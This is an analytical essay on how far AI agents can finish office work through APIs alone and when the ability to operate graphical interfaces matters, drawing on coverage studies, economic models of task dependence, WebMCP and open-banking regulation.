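Most of the APIs Peng examined are good at creating, reading, updating and deleting records, but weaker at analysis, configuration and connecting one product to another. Peng says this is because companies built these APIs to exchange data with other programs, not to run the whole product. An agent asked to set up a project management tool, connect it to GitHub and report the team's progress every week would run into gaps at every stage after creating the tasks.

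For example, the note-taking and database product Notion scored 0.35. Its API concentrates on database operations and leaves out permissions management and the AI assistant. Chakra's *Don't Bet on One Sensor* reports that Notion's MCP tools can't configure a database view or change who has access. It also reports on two design programs, saying that Figma's MCP server mostly reads designs and Canva's covers only a fraction of the product. Chakra sells training environments that combine APIs and graphical interfaces, so it benefits if neither is sufficient.

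A more basic problem with creative software is that tasks such as moving a title until it looks right against the picture are hard to break down into separate requests. The median readiness score for creative products was 0.41, compared with 0.69 for developer tools, whose customers expect to write programs that use them.

Peng counted each function once, however often people use it. A company may change its permissions twice a year and update its records a thousand times a day, so the 28.5 per cent of functions without full coverage could account for much more or much less than 28.5 per cent of the work. The scores also depend on one expert's judgement. Peng published the evidence behind every score so that others can check it, but didn't include a second person's scores. Another expert would be most likely to disagree about whether a function had partial or full coverage.

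### What agents did with only an API

Peng also tested whether agents could use the functions that APIs do cover. The test used ten open-source products that Peng could install locally, including the photo library Immich and the document archive Paperless-ngx. Agents had administrator access but could act only by sending API requests. Peng judged success by the state of the product's database afterwards, not by the agent's own report.

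Claude Opus 4.8 completed 56 of the 58 tasks for which a full API existed. In one of its two failures, it created a saved view in Paperless-ngx but left out some required details. In the other, Immich accepted a change to its settings only if the request contained all the settings, and the agent couldn't assemble a valid set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 tasks, and Gemma 4, a Google model that Peng ran locally, completed 45. When Peng removed everything from the documentation except the type and address of each request, Opus 4.8's total fell to 50.

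None of the models completed any of the 19 tasks for which the API had no call. The rules of the test guaranteed this, because the agents could use only the API and Peng had told them to report that they couldn't do a task if they found no suitable call. Peng therefore uses these tasks to check the classification and the database tests, not to measure the agents' ability.

A twentieth task involved restoring an earlier version of a page in BookStack, a program for writing shared manuals, which has no API call for this. The agent got the same result by editing the current page until it matched the old one. Peng excluded the task because the API turned out to be sufficient, but it shows that a missing function doesn't always block a job. Callable coverage may therefore understate what an agent good at finding workarounds can finish.

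### Services outside the sample

Peng included only products with public developer documentation, so software with no API was unlikely to be sampled. The 71.5 per cent figure therefore probably overstates coverage across all the services an office uses, especially the little-used ones.

The size of that tail is hard to establish. The closest thing to a count is a spring 2026 scan of 200,000 of the most visited web domains, described in Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* Fewer than 15 had an API Catalog or an MCP Server Card. But Search Engine Journal's *All you need to know about Cloudflare's agent readiness score* explains that an API Catalog is an index of a site's API that software can find at a standard address, and a site can have an API without publishing this index. The scan therefore shows that agents can rarely discover an API through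 these new standards, but it doesn't measure how many sites have one. The most visited sites are also a poor guide to local caterers and printers.

No comparable count appears to exist for government portals, small firms or the old core systems of banks and insurers. The evidence for these is mostly individual cases, such as the reimbursement program that employees can reach only through a remote Windows desktop.

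Customised business software is another likely source of gaps. Ashton Chew, an engineer at a start-up that works on training AI models, gives an example in HackerNoon's *The Screen Is the API*. He describes how a company might approve purchases in SAP, a widely used system for running large businesses. An order goes through automatically if an existing contract covers the full amount. Otherwise, the department manager and the finance department must both approve it, and a table written for that company determines who has the authority. Chew argues that most business software will never get a proper MCP connector because too few people would use one to justify the cost of building it.

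That is an opinion from someone whose company benefits if agents need training on screens, and a program may still be able to handle a customised process. The consultants who wrote the approval rules could also build an API for them, but they may have no reason to do so for a process that one company uses a few times a month.

### From missing functions to unfinished jobs

Coverage of 71.5 per cent sounds high, but a job usually needs more than one function. Suppose a job has *n* steps, a share *c* of all steps have an API, and an agent completes each remaining step on the screen with probability *r*. If API steps always succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing any one step is *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*, and the chance of finishing the job is

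(*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table below uses Peng's coverage for *c*. It is an illustration, not an estimate of real jobs, because Peng counted functions in products rather than steps in people's work.

| Steps in the job | API only (*r* = 0) | Screen steps succeed 60% of the time | Screen steps succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 89% | 97% |
| 5 | 19% | 55% | 87% |
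| 10 | 3.5% | 30% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 9% | 56% |

When APIs cover 71.5 per cent of steps, an agent with only APIs finishes about one ten-step job in 29. If it can also complete nine in ten of the missing steps on the screen, it finishes three in four, about 21 times as many.

The size of this increase depends a good deal on the assumptions. If partial APIs are good enough for the job, coverage rises to 88 per cent. An API-only agent then finishes 28 per cent of ten-step jobs, while an agent that can also use the screen with 90 per cent reliability finishes 89 per cent, about three times as many. If three in ten of the steps involve services with no API, and the other seven have Peng's average coverage, overall coverage falls to about 50 per cent. The API-only agent then finishes one job in a thousand, and the agent that can also use the screen finishes 60 per cent.

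Treating API steps as certain to succeed is also generous. Opus 4.8 completed 97 per cent of Peng's covered tasks. At that rate, it would finish only about 70 per cent of ten-step jobs even if every step had an API. With the original coverage and 90 per cent reliability on the screen, accounting for API failures would lower its chance of finishing from 75 to 58 per cent.

*r* may also be lower for the missing steps than general tests of screen skill suggest, because those steps often involve specialised software. Chew cites SCUBA, a test of agents in the customer-management system Salesforce. Open-source models completed less than 5 per cent of its tasks without preparation, and success rates rose to 50 per cent when the agents had demonstrations.

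### Gaps in the same jobs

The assumption of independence matters even more than the value of *c*. Missing functions might be scattered across everyone's work or concentrated in a few kinds of job.

If the gaps are as concentrated as possible, every job is either entirely callable through an API or entirely on the screen. An API-only agent then finishes 71.5 per cent of jobs, which is also the share of steps that are callable. No other distribution of the gaps would let it finish more, because it can finish a job only if all ten steps are callable.

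At the other extreme, every job might contain two or three of the missing steps. The API-only agent would then finish nothing. For ten-step jobs, the results are:

| Where the missing steps are | API only | 60% screen reliability | 90% screen reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three in every job | 0% | 24% | 74% |
| Spread at random | 3.5% | 30% | 75% |
| All in the same jobs | 71.5% | 72% | 81% |

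Average coverage is the same in all three rows, but in the last row even good screen skill raises the number of finished jobs by only about a seventh, because each remaining job requires ten consecutive successful screen steps, which the agent manages only 35 per cent of the time.

Real work probably falls between the last two rows. In Peng's results, the gaps clearly cluster by product. A programmer who works mostly in GitHub may rarely meet one, while a video editor who uses CapCut has almost no API to use. The office manager's work is more mixed. Organising a staff event might involve a calendar, a spreadsheet, a caterer's website and the company's approval system, and one missing API could leave the job unfinished. Nobody appears to have traced a large sample of such jobs to see where the gaps fall.

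### O-rings and weak links

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is the standard economic model of this kind of dependence. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other components worked. Kremer multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. If *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on measure how much of the product's value survives each task, output is proportional to *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*n*</sub>. In the illustration above, *q* is 1 for a step with an API and *r* for a step on the screen.

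Kremer's *q* can also represent a partial loss of value. Many office jobs are more like a garment with a slight flaw, which still sells for half price, than a shuttle with a faulty seal, which is lost. A sales report without its chart may still be useful, so counting only fully finished jobs exaggerates the harm some gaps do.

Multiplication makes an improvement to one task more valuable when the others go well. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, conclude that automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the next. They also criticise the common practice of estimating how far AI will displace workers by averaging over the tasks in a job. When tasks depend on each other, such averages overstate displacement, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. As a measure of finished work, callable coverage has the same limitation, since an average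 doesn't show where the bottlenecks are.

Bottlenecks can be severe across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of "weak links", in which even an infinite amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

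This supports the view that extending an agent's reach could matter a lot. A faster API agent still can't complete a step that has no API, whereas a mediocre screen agent might. But the 87 per cent figure is tentative. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks industries had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". They also looked at tasks like planting seed and didn't examine software interfaces.

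The order of tasks also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a worwho lets AI perform several steps in a row and checks only the last. Suppose a job has two steps that suit AI, which take 8 units of time each by hand, and two that don't, which take 6 each. AI completes a suitable step 70 per cent of the time, and each check takes 6 units. Getting one suitable step done with AI therefore takes 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 units on average, longer than the 8 it takes by hand.

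If the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check can cover both. Together they then take an average of 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 units instead of 16, and the whole job takes 24.2. If an unsuitable step separates them, the saving disappears and the worker does everything by hand. A missing API in the middle of a job could have the same effect, because a person has to take over there and interrupt the agent's work.

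Demirer and colleagues also give an example that makes unreliable screen skill look more useful than the formula suggests. AI attempts three steps in a row, with success probabilities of 95, 30 and 90 per cent, so it completes all three about 26 per cent of the time. The worker checks the result after each attempt, which takes 4 units, and tries again if it is wrong. This takes 15.6 units on average, compared with 35.4 if the worker does the first two steps by hand. Using AI for the middle step pays off even though it usually fails, because that step connects the other two.

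The example depends on errors being easy to notice and retries being harmless. That may be true of a draft report, but three failed attempts to order lunch for forty people could leave the office with duplicate orders.

Their data give some evidence that the order of steps matters. Steps that people give to AI appear next to each other more often than chance would predict, and processes whose AI-suited steps are scattered use less AI. The data combine records of how people use Claude with lists of business tasks, some of which a language model put in order. They don't distinguish APIs from screens, so they support the general mechanism but not any particular estimate of what screen skill adds.

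### A person for the missing step

The 3.5 per cent figure counts a job as unfinished if an agent can't do every step alone, but in an office somebody can usually do the missing step. For example, the agent prepares the order, the manager spends two minutes on the caterer's website, and the agent records the invoice. If this works well, API-only agents could already do much of the work, and skill with graphical interfaces would only save the manager those two minutes.

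How much time the agent saves depends on how long it takes to hand the job over. Suppose a ten-step job takes a person an hour, or six minutes per step, and three of the steps have no API. Each time the agent passes the job to a person, they need *h* minutes to find out what it has done and where to continue. The person spends 18 + *h* minutes in total if the three steps are consecutive, because they take over only once, and 18 + 3*h* minutes if the steps are in different parts of the job.

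| Who does the work | Human time if *h* = 2 | Human time if *h* = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| API agent; person does three separate steps | 24 minutes | 60 minutes |
| API agent; person does three consecutive steps | 20 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Agent completes 90% of screen steps and passes on its failures | 2.4 minutes | 6 minutes |

If handoffs are quick, an API agent working with a person saves 36 minutes of the original hour, and the ability to use the screen saves about 22 more. If there are slow handoffs in three different places, the API agent saves nothing, so nearly all the benefit comes from using the screen.

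The last row assumes that the agent recognises its own failures, which agents on long tasks often don't. If a person spent two minutes catching up and two minutes checking each screen step, then redid the failures, the total would be about 14 minutes instead of 2.4. Screen skill would then save 10 minutes over the API agent with quick handoffs, instead of 22.

Demirer and colleagues describe the points where a handoff takes little effort as natural seams. At these points the work has produced something complete, such as a finished design or an approved specification, which the next person can understand without knowing everything that came before. Handing off a half-built spreadsheet takes more effort because the person has to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

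The functions that Peng found on the screen differ in how easily they can be left to a person. Configuration often takes little effort, since somebody can set a project's permissions once and the agent can then update its tasks for months. A weekly chart comes up more often, but it tends to be at the end of a job, so a person can add it to an otherwise finished report. Visual editing is harder to separate because it may be most of the job. If the agent can name and upload a video but can't edit it, the person still has nearly all the work to do.

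Old databases create a different problem, because the same small gap comes up in every case. In Zhang and colleagues' imagined bank, a clerk has to update the customer database for each loan. If each file needed 24 minutes of human help, a thousand files would take 400 hours. A loan might also be delayed overnight until the clerk is available, even though the step itself is short. Neither the extra hours nor the delay would matter much to a manager who organises two events a year.

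The person who does the remaining steps may also do them better, because they have more time for each. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas explains this part of Gans and Goldfarb's model. A worker with 40 hours and ten equally important tasks spends four hours on each. If machines take over seven of the tasks, the worker has more than 13 hours for each of the other three. Output can rise even if the machines are slightly worse than the worker at the tasks they took over. A company may therefore be happy with an agent that leaves some steps to people.

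The firm's incentive to automate a job grows when only one task remains. The newsletter gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The firm keeps paying the worker's wages if 19 other tasks still need a person, but can save the whole wage if that task was the last. On this reasoning, firms will pay much more to remove the final screen step from a job than to remove the first.

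### A steep slope

Under the formula, the share of finished jobs rises with screen skill without any sudden jump, but it rises much faster as the agent improves. In the ten-step illustration with gaps spread at random, raising screen reliability from 0 to 1 per cent adds about 0.14 percentage points to the share of finished jobs. At 90 per cent reliability, another percentage point adds about 2.2, or roughly 16 times as much.

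An agent needs to complete about 77 per cent of screen steps to finish half of these jobs, and about 98 per cent to finish 95 per cent of them. An agent that operates a screen badly therefore finishes only slightly more of them alone than one that can't operate it at all. If OSWorld scores roughly approximate *r*, the best model in the original OSWorld study, which scored 12 per cent, would finish about 6 per cent of the jobs. OpenAI's agent of January 2025, at 38 per cent, would finish 14 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, at 86 per cent, would finish 67 per cent. The comparison is loose because OSWorld uses familiar programs, but it shows that most of the gain can come well after agents first learn to use a screen.

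An individual company may still change abruptly. It might keep a clerk on every loan file until the agent reaches 98 per cent, then stop assigning clerks to routine files within a month. One commenter on the newsletter's post predicts that firms will wait until a job has only one task left to automate and then replace the whole job overnight. Demirer and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model. As AI improves, the best arrangement of work stays the same for a while and then switches to one in which AI does more consecutive steps. The old and new arrangements cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the cost of the work doesn't suddenly drop, but it usually begins to fall faster as AI improves further.

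Jones and Tonetti reach much the same conclusion about whole industries. When machines improve gradually, a firm replaces labour when the two cost the same, so the replacement adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving faster than people do. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also finds that smooth technological improvements shift the content of jobs gradually, but that standardised interfaces can cause sudden reorganisation.

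Companies will also reach their switching points at different times. Their jobs differ in the number of steps, the gaps and how much harm a mistake would do, so a caterer's order form may be safe to leave to an agent years before a bank's customer database is. Even if each company reorganised overnight, total output would rise gradually unless many of them did so at the same time. That could happen if one new model became reliable enough for many similar jobs, such as processing invoices in the same accounting program.

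## Other ways to reach services built for people

Suppose the office's caterer takes orders only through its website. An agent that can use graphical interfaces can fill in the order form itself. An agent without that skill could still order if the caterer added an interface for agents, if a developer built one without the caterer's help, or if the agent paid a person to fill in the form. If these substitutes work for most of the long tail of services, skill with graphical interfaces is worth less than the arithmetic of missing steps suggests.

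### Why some providers open up

The number of MCP servers has grown quickly since 2024. Chakra put it at more than 5,800 in early 2026 but gave no source. Such a count doesn't distinguish a server that covers a whole product from one that covers a tenth of it.

Salesforce, whose customer-management system many sales teams use all day, has gone further than most. It launched Headless 360 on 15 April, according to PPC Land's *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents* (2026). "Headless" software works without a screen. In the headline of its announcement, Salesforce claims that everything on the platform is now an API, an MCP tool or a CLI command, but in the text below it promises only "the capabilities your agents need most", including more than 60 new MCP tools. By October the company was selling the product as AIforce, according to the newsletter AI Central.

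Salesforce justifies the change on its *Headless Toolkit* page by claiming that "AI agents cannot navigate user interfaces to get work done". That was already untrue of short tasks. The commercial reasoning in the announcement is stronger. An agent that updates a sale through MCP still needs the customer's records, the company's approval rules and the employee's permissions, all of which are in Salesforce. The customer therefore keeps paying even if nobody opens the website.

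AI Central points out that business software companies have usually resisted headless designs because a familiar interface helps them keep customers. Staff who have spent years learning one set of menus don't want to learn another, but an agent can read a rival's list of tools in seconds. Salesforce loses some of that advantage too, but it is less vulnerable than most because its customers' years of records and approval rules are much harder to move than their staff's habits.

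Other providers would lose their income. A website funded by advertising earns nothing from an API call that displays no adverts, and an airline that sells seat upgrades during booking has fewer chances to sell them. A single company can both gain and lose from agents. PPC Land's *Chrome's WebMCP could end AI agents' pixel parsing nightmare* reports that Amazon opened its advertising APIs to agents through MCP in February 2026. Amazon earns revenue when agents buy adverts, but agents shopping on its site ignore the sponsored products.

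The caterer has neither problem. It would probably welcome orders from agents, but it may get too few to justify paying a developer. Even standards that take little work to adopt spread slowly among websites whose owners see no immediate benefit. In Cloudflare's scan of popular domains, 78 per cent had a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Only 4 per cent had added the few lines that state how AI companies may use their content, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026).

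### Tools inside a web page

WebMCP is an attempt to make opening up cheap for ordinary websites. It is a proposal for browsers, drafted in a community group of the W3C, the web's standards body. The caterer's page would register its order form as a tool, roughly like this:

```
registerTool({
  name: "order_lunch",
  description: "Order a buffet for delivery",
  inputSchema: { date, guests, menu },
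  execute: submitOrderForm
})
```

When the agent opens the page, the browser gives it the tool's name, description and list of fields. The agent supplies a date, a number of guests and a menu. The browser then runs the page's own `submitOrderForm` function in the user's logged-in session and returns the result as structured data. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, explains that using the existing session saves the developer from rebuilding the user's login and basket on a separate server, which an ordinary MCP connection may require.

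In a booking demonstration by Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an agent can call one of three tools instead of interpreting about 40 elements of the page to work out, for example, which box is the date. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the notice of the trial in Google's Chrome browser, says that some sites may have to duplicate functions they already have. It also describes a lighter version that only adds labels to an existing form.

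The caterer would still have to add those labels, but a company that hosts many small sites can do the work for all of them. In August 2026 Shopify, which runs online shops for more than a million merchants, added WebMCP tools to every shop built with Liquid, its standard template language. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) says that merchants have nothing to install. If the stationery shop is on Shopify, an agent can now use these tools to search its catalogue and fill a basket, though the owner may not know the tools exist.

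This is the best evidence that the long tail can shrink without thousands of small firms each hiring a developer. But this approach helps only firms on a large platform, and the platform can supply tools only for what those firms have in common. Shopify can write one basket tool for a million shops, but no platform can write one for an insurer's own claims system. Cloudflare also lets site owners switch on WebMCP from a dashboard. Its *Give any website a WebMCP interface* lists two packs of tools as on by default, but one of them reads provenance records attached to images, which doesn't help an agent place an order.

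The Shopify tools also do not complete a purchase. One takes the shopper to the checkout with a full basket but does not place the order, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* mentions that the checkout page registers its own tools. An agent that finds no suitable tool there has to click the remaining buttons or leave them to the shopper.

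WebMCP needs an open browser tab, according to The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*. Few agents can use it so far. ChatGPT's desktop browser gained support on 25 August, but not for customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan, who include many of the offices that might want it. Chrome and Microsoft's Edge are still running trials, and Chromium's notice gives version 157 as the estimated full release in Chrome. Search Engine Journal reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is neutral and that the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, oppose the proposal. The *WebMCP* guide lists both positions as still under discussion. W3C minutes (2026) show that the organization's architecture reviewers had not responded by 20 August.

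There is also little evidence that agents use the tools. Search Engine Journal found no published figures for tool calls, completed tasks or purchases, and no performance comparison to support the claim that the tools are faster and more reliable than clicking. Shopify's change shows that a very large number of shops can gain a structured interface in a day, but not yet that agents buy more from them.

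### Building an interface without the provider

Researchers have also tried to automate the work of building an interface. An early system is part of *ComputerRL*, a project from Tsinghua University and the AI company Z.AI. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ComputerRL*, describe how it builds an API for a desktop program in three stages:

1. A person supplies examples of tasks. A language model works out which functions they need and which of these the program's existing API lacks.
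2. The model writes the missing functions in Python, using code libraries chosen for that program.
3. The model writes tests and runs them. If a function crashes or gives the wrong result, the model sees the error and tries again.

An agent using GPT-4o completed 11.2 per cent of OSWorld's tasks when limited to the screen and 26.2 per cent when it could also call the new functions. The gain was largest in office and professional software and smallest in tasks that used more than one program, where the success rate rose only from 7.5 to 10.8 per cent. GPT-4o was a weak screen agent by 2026 standards, so a current model would gain less from the same functions.

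*ASIL* replaces the screen entirely with an adapter for each program, which describes the program's current state as text and offers actions such as "rename this layer". To build an adapter, ASIL's developers first look for the most direct way into the program, which may be the file format, a built-in scripting language or a service's API. GPT-5.4 took 25 seconds to write a working adapter with two actions for Gitea, a code-hosting program, from a 97-line description of its API that people had already reviewed. Finding the way in and designing the tests still took human work.

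Across 380 tasks in 15 programs, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent through ASIL and 6.6 per cent through the screen. The test probably understates what the model can do with a screen, since it passed well over half the tasks that way in both Zhou and colleagues' test and Wei and colleagues'. ASIL's tasks are harder by design, but GPT-5.4 scored only 15 per cent through the screen even on an easier set meant to resemble OSWorld. The comparison is also uneven because only the ASIL agents received hints about what counted as success, although the effect of the hints seems modest. In a check of 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 29 with them and 26 without.

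In a smaller but more informative comparison, on 60 LibreOffice tasks without hints, ASIL beat LibreOffice's own programming interface by 28 to 38 points, depending on the model. So an existing API can be much less useful to an agent than one designed for agents. On 20 tasks in draw.io, which already has MCP tools, ASIL did no better than those tools.

In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents the same tasks in four releases each of six desktop programs. The agents could use only each program's software development kit (SDK), the set of functions it offers to programmers. They did better with the newest release than with the oldest in every case. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33 to 65 per cent. Agents did better partly because newer releases had single functions for jobs that used to take many calls, and partly because those releases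 described their functions more clearly.

Wu and colleagues' system, ANIS, takes only these design rules from the history. To find the commands, it lists every operation and setting that the installed program reveals while running and tries each one. It then saves the file, reopens it and keeps the command only if the change is still there. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes something with one that reads the result, so that an agent can check its work. When the same sequence of commands appears in at least three requests, ANIS can combine it into a single command. Building an interface took 17 to 36 hours per program.

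| System | What it needs from the program | Without the new interface | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Code libraries that can control it | 11.2% (screen) | 26.2% (screen as well) |
| *ASIL*, with GPT-5.4 | A readable file format, a scripting language or an API | 6.6% (screen) | 81.6% (with hints) |
| Wu and colleagues, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | An installed copy that reveals its operations | 68.5% (the program's SDK) | 74.5% |

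The last row counts a task as passed if any one of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. It also shows that little of the success depended on the generated interface, since the agent could already complete 68.5 per cent of the tasks with functions that the programs' developers had published. ANIS raised that figure by six percentage points and cut the text the model had to process by about three-quarters. These gains are useful, but ANIS did not give the agent access to any program it couldn't already use.

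All three systems need some access to the software other than through the screen. *ASIL* states that a closed program is out of reach if nobody can unpack its files and it has no scripting language or API. The reimbursement program that employees reach through a remote Windows desktop is probably in that position, because their computers receive only a picture of it.

For the caterer's website, a developer can record the message that the browser sends when a person presses the order button, then write a script that sends similar messages. The script needs no file or source code, but it works only until the caterer changes the site or blocks it. An agent could write such a script too, perhaps after ordering once through the page to see what the browser sends. In that case, it would need skill with graphical interfaces only for the first order and again whenever the site changed.

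### Hiring a person through an API

Software has been able to hire people since 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A program posts a task with a description, a payment amount and a deadline. A worker accepts the task and submits an answer. Once the program approves the answer, Amazon pays the worker from money the customer deposited earlier. Companies used the service for work such as labeling photographs and copying text from receipts, and the programs that posted the tasks needed no intelligence.

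The marketplaces that appeared in 2026 offer AI agents much the same service and extend it to errands away from a computer. The preprint that Zhu and Cai cite counted tasks posted on RentAHuman, the best known of them, but a posted task may attract no suitable worker, and a worker may finish one and not be paid. The number of sign-ups is even weaker evidence, because signing up takes almost no effort. No independent count of completed and paid jobs appears to be public, so Mechanical Turk remains the better evidence that hiring through an API works on a large scale.

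As a rough comparison, if a person earning $15 an hour takes five minutes to fill in the caterer's form, the work costs $1.25, or $1.50 with a 20 per cent marketplace fee, long Amazon's standard rate. A screen agent that uses about 700,000 tokens, as in the earlier 30-step example, costs $2.09 at an illustrative $3 per million. If the AI company charges a tenth of that price for material the model has already read, the cost falls to about 33 cents.

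Mistakes can matter more than either price. The table assumes that the agent gets 14 per cent of forms wrong, which is Claude Fable 5's failure rate on OSWorld, and that nobody notices in time. It gives two error rates for the person, because people failed about 28 per cent of OSWorld's tasks in the original study but would probably do better on a lunch order.

| Who fills in the form | Price | Average cost if a mistake costs $2 | Average cost if a mistake costs $50 |
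|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, wrong 14% of the time | $0.33 | $0.61 | $7.33 |
| Person, wrong 4% of the time | $1.50 | $1.58 | $3.50 |
| Person, wrong 28% of the time | $1.50 | $2.06 | $15.50 |

A careful person is cheaper once a mistake costs more than about $12, as one easily does when the order is lunch for forty people.

For long jobs, hiring a person can cost less than using an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 for an OSWorld 2.0 task that takes a person 1.6 hours, and it usually left the task unfinished. A person who charges less than $37.50 an hour would cost less, even with the same fee added. Prices for AI models tend to fall and their success rates have risen since, so people may not keep this advantage.

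Hiring a stranger has other drawbacks. Somebody has to accept the task first, which could take minutes or a day. More importantly, many forms are behind a login. An office might let a stranger fill in a public order form, but a bank can't give a stranger the password to its customer database. For that work, the only realistic substitute is an employee, and using one involves delays and handoffs.

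### What is left for the screen

Each substitute reaches a different part of the long tail:

| Kind of service | Best substitute | What still needs a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Large business platform | The provider's own API or MCP tools | Functions the provider leaves out |
| Shop on a hosted platform | WebMCP tools added by the platform | Steps without a tool; agents that lack WebMCP |
| Desktop program with open files or scripts | A generated interface | Work judged by eye, such as photo editing |
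| Small firm's own website | A copied web request or a hired person | Rare orders that don't justify a script or a wait |
| Closed program behind a company login | An employee | Nearly everything, if the work is to be automatic |

An agent therefore doesn't strictly need skill with graphical interfaces to use most individual services. The advantage of that skill is that it covers all five rows, so no one has to work out which substitute applies. For an office that uses each of sixty services twice a year, that convenience may be most of the value.

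The need for skill with graphical interfaces is shrinking fairly quickly in the first two rows but shows little sign of changing in the last. Companies that sell agents still build them to use both software connections and screens. When OpenAI introduced Dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September 2026, it connected them to more than four thousand applications through plugins, AI Central reports, but also gave each one its own computer and browser. ChatGPT's browser uses a site's WebMCP tools where they exist and otherwise clicks and types, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser*. These companies could save money by dropping screen use if their customers rarely needed it.

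The benefit of screen skill will also shrink more slowly than the gaps in API coverage. In the earlier illustration, with ten-step jobs and gaps spread at random, an agent that is 90 per cent reliable on the screen finishes about 71 percentage points more jobs than one limited to APIs. Raising coverage from 71.5 to 90 per cent would close about two-thirds of the gaps, but the difference would still be 56 points, because about two-thirds of the jobs would still contain at least one step with no API. At 98 per cent coverage, nearly one job in five would contain such a step, and the difference would be 16 points.

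## Who decides whether software may act

A stationery shop that issues an API key has agreed to let software place orders. But if an agent orders through the shop's website with the office manager's password, the shop may never know that software was involved. Programs can already buy, pay and hire through APIs, so businesses' loss of control over whether software may act is the best remaining reason to think that skill with graphical interfaces marks a threshold.

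### What a key allows and a password doesn't

An API normally exists because the provider chose to build it, and the provider can limit what each key permits. For example, a developer who wants to run one of OpenAI's hosted agents first creates a key with permissions such as `api.agents.read` and `api.agents.write`. The provider can also meter each customer's use, as OpenAI's *Agents API* does by charging for model usage at standard rates. If something goes wrong, the provider can cancel one key without affecting the rest of the account.

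A password usually lets whoever uses it do everything its owner can. With the office manager's login, an agent can order paper, but it can also download old invoices, change the delivery address or close the account. As Peng also points out, the agent has no credential of its own that limits what it can do. If the shop wants to keep the manager as a customer but stop the agent, it has to tell the two apart.

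The agent's developer can still set tight limits. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the agent can take screenshots and left-click a single control. In another, it can type only the name "Mira" into a visitor badge form and press the button that creates the badge. These limits are as narrow as those on many API keys, but the website's provider doesn't set them and can't check that they are in place.

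A conflict arises when an outside provider objects to an agent using its software, or would object if it knew. Nobody's wishes are overridden if the provider is willing to deal with agents, or if the company using the software owns it. For example, an insurer that lets an agent work in its own claims system has consented to that use.

### Bank passwords and open banking

Banks faced this problem long before AI agents. From around 2000, budgeting services asked customers for their online banking usernames and passwords. The service's software logged in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the account pages, a practice called screen scraping. A developer wrote a script for each bank and repaired it when the bank changed its pages. The bank had not agreed to this, and a password that let the service read an account often let it move money too.

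Open banking replaces the shared password with an API. The customer picks a bank in the budgeting app, logs in on the bank's page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank gives the app a token that can read those accounts and nothing else. The app never sees the password, and the customer can withdraw the token.

The European Union made such access a legal right in its second payment services directive, PSD2, which has applied since 2018. Banks must let licensed firms read accounts and start payments when the customer consents, and can't demand a contract first. Technical standards that took effect in 2019 require these firms to identify themselves to the bank, so they can no longer pose as the customer. Most large banks met the requirements with an API, but the standards also let a bank open its ordinary online banking pages to identified firms, so software can still legally reach bank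 data through the screen.

PSD2 also shows that a provider isn't always free to choose whether to give access through an API. A European bank can't refuse a licensed firm just because it would rather keep the customer to itself. The customer and the regulator make most of the decision, which the bank carries out through its API.

The United States has moved more slowly. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised detailed rules covering credit cards and most everyday bank accounts. Under these rules, banks must supply data to authorised firms through a developer interface, generally free of charge, and must not let firms access that interface with the customer's own password.

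The CFPB can't currently enforce these 2024 rules, though they remain on the books. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* explains that a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement after finding that the rules probably exceeded the bureau's authority. An appeal is on hold while the bureau rewrites them. The CFPB has since sent a replacement proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 "Open Banking" Proposal To OIRA For Review*. Ward (2026), in *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*, still described the rewrite as "forthcoming" on 1 September. Some states are considering rules of their own.

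The bureau had not published the proposal's contents when it sent the text for review. In its earlier request for comments, it asked whether banks should be able to charge for access and who may act as a consumer's representative. A small developer of AI agents may not be able to afford high API fees, and a narrow definition of "representative" could exclude an AI company that the customer has chosen. Either outcome would give developers a reason to go back to using customers' passwords.

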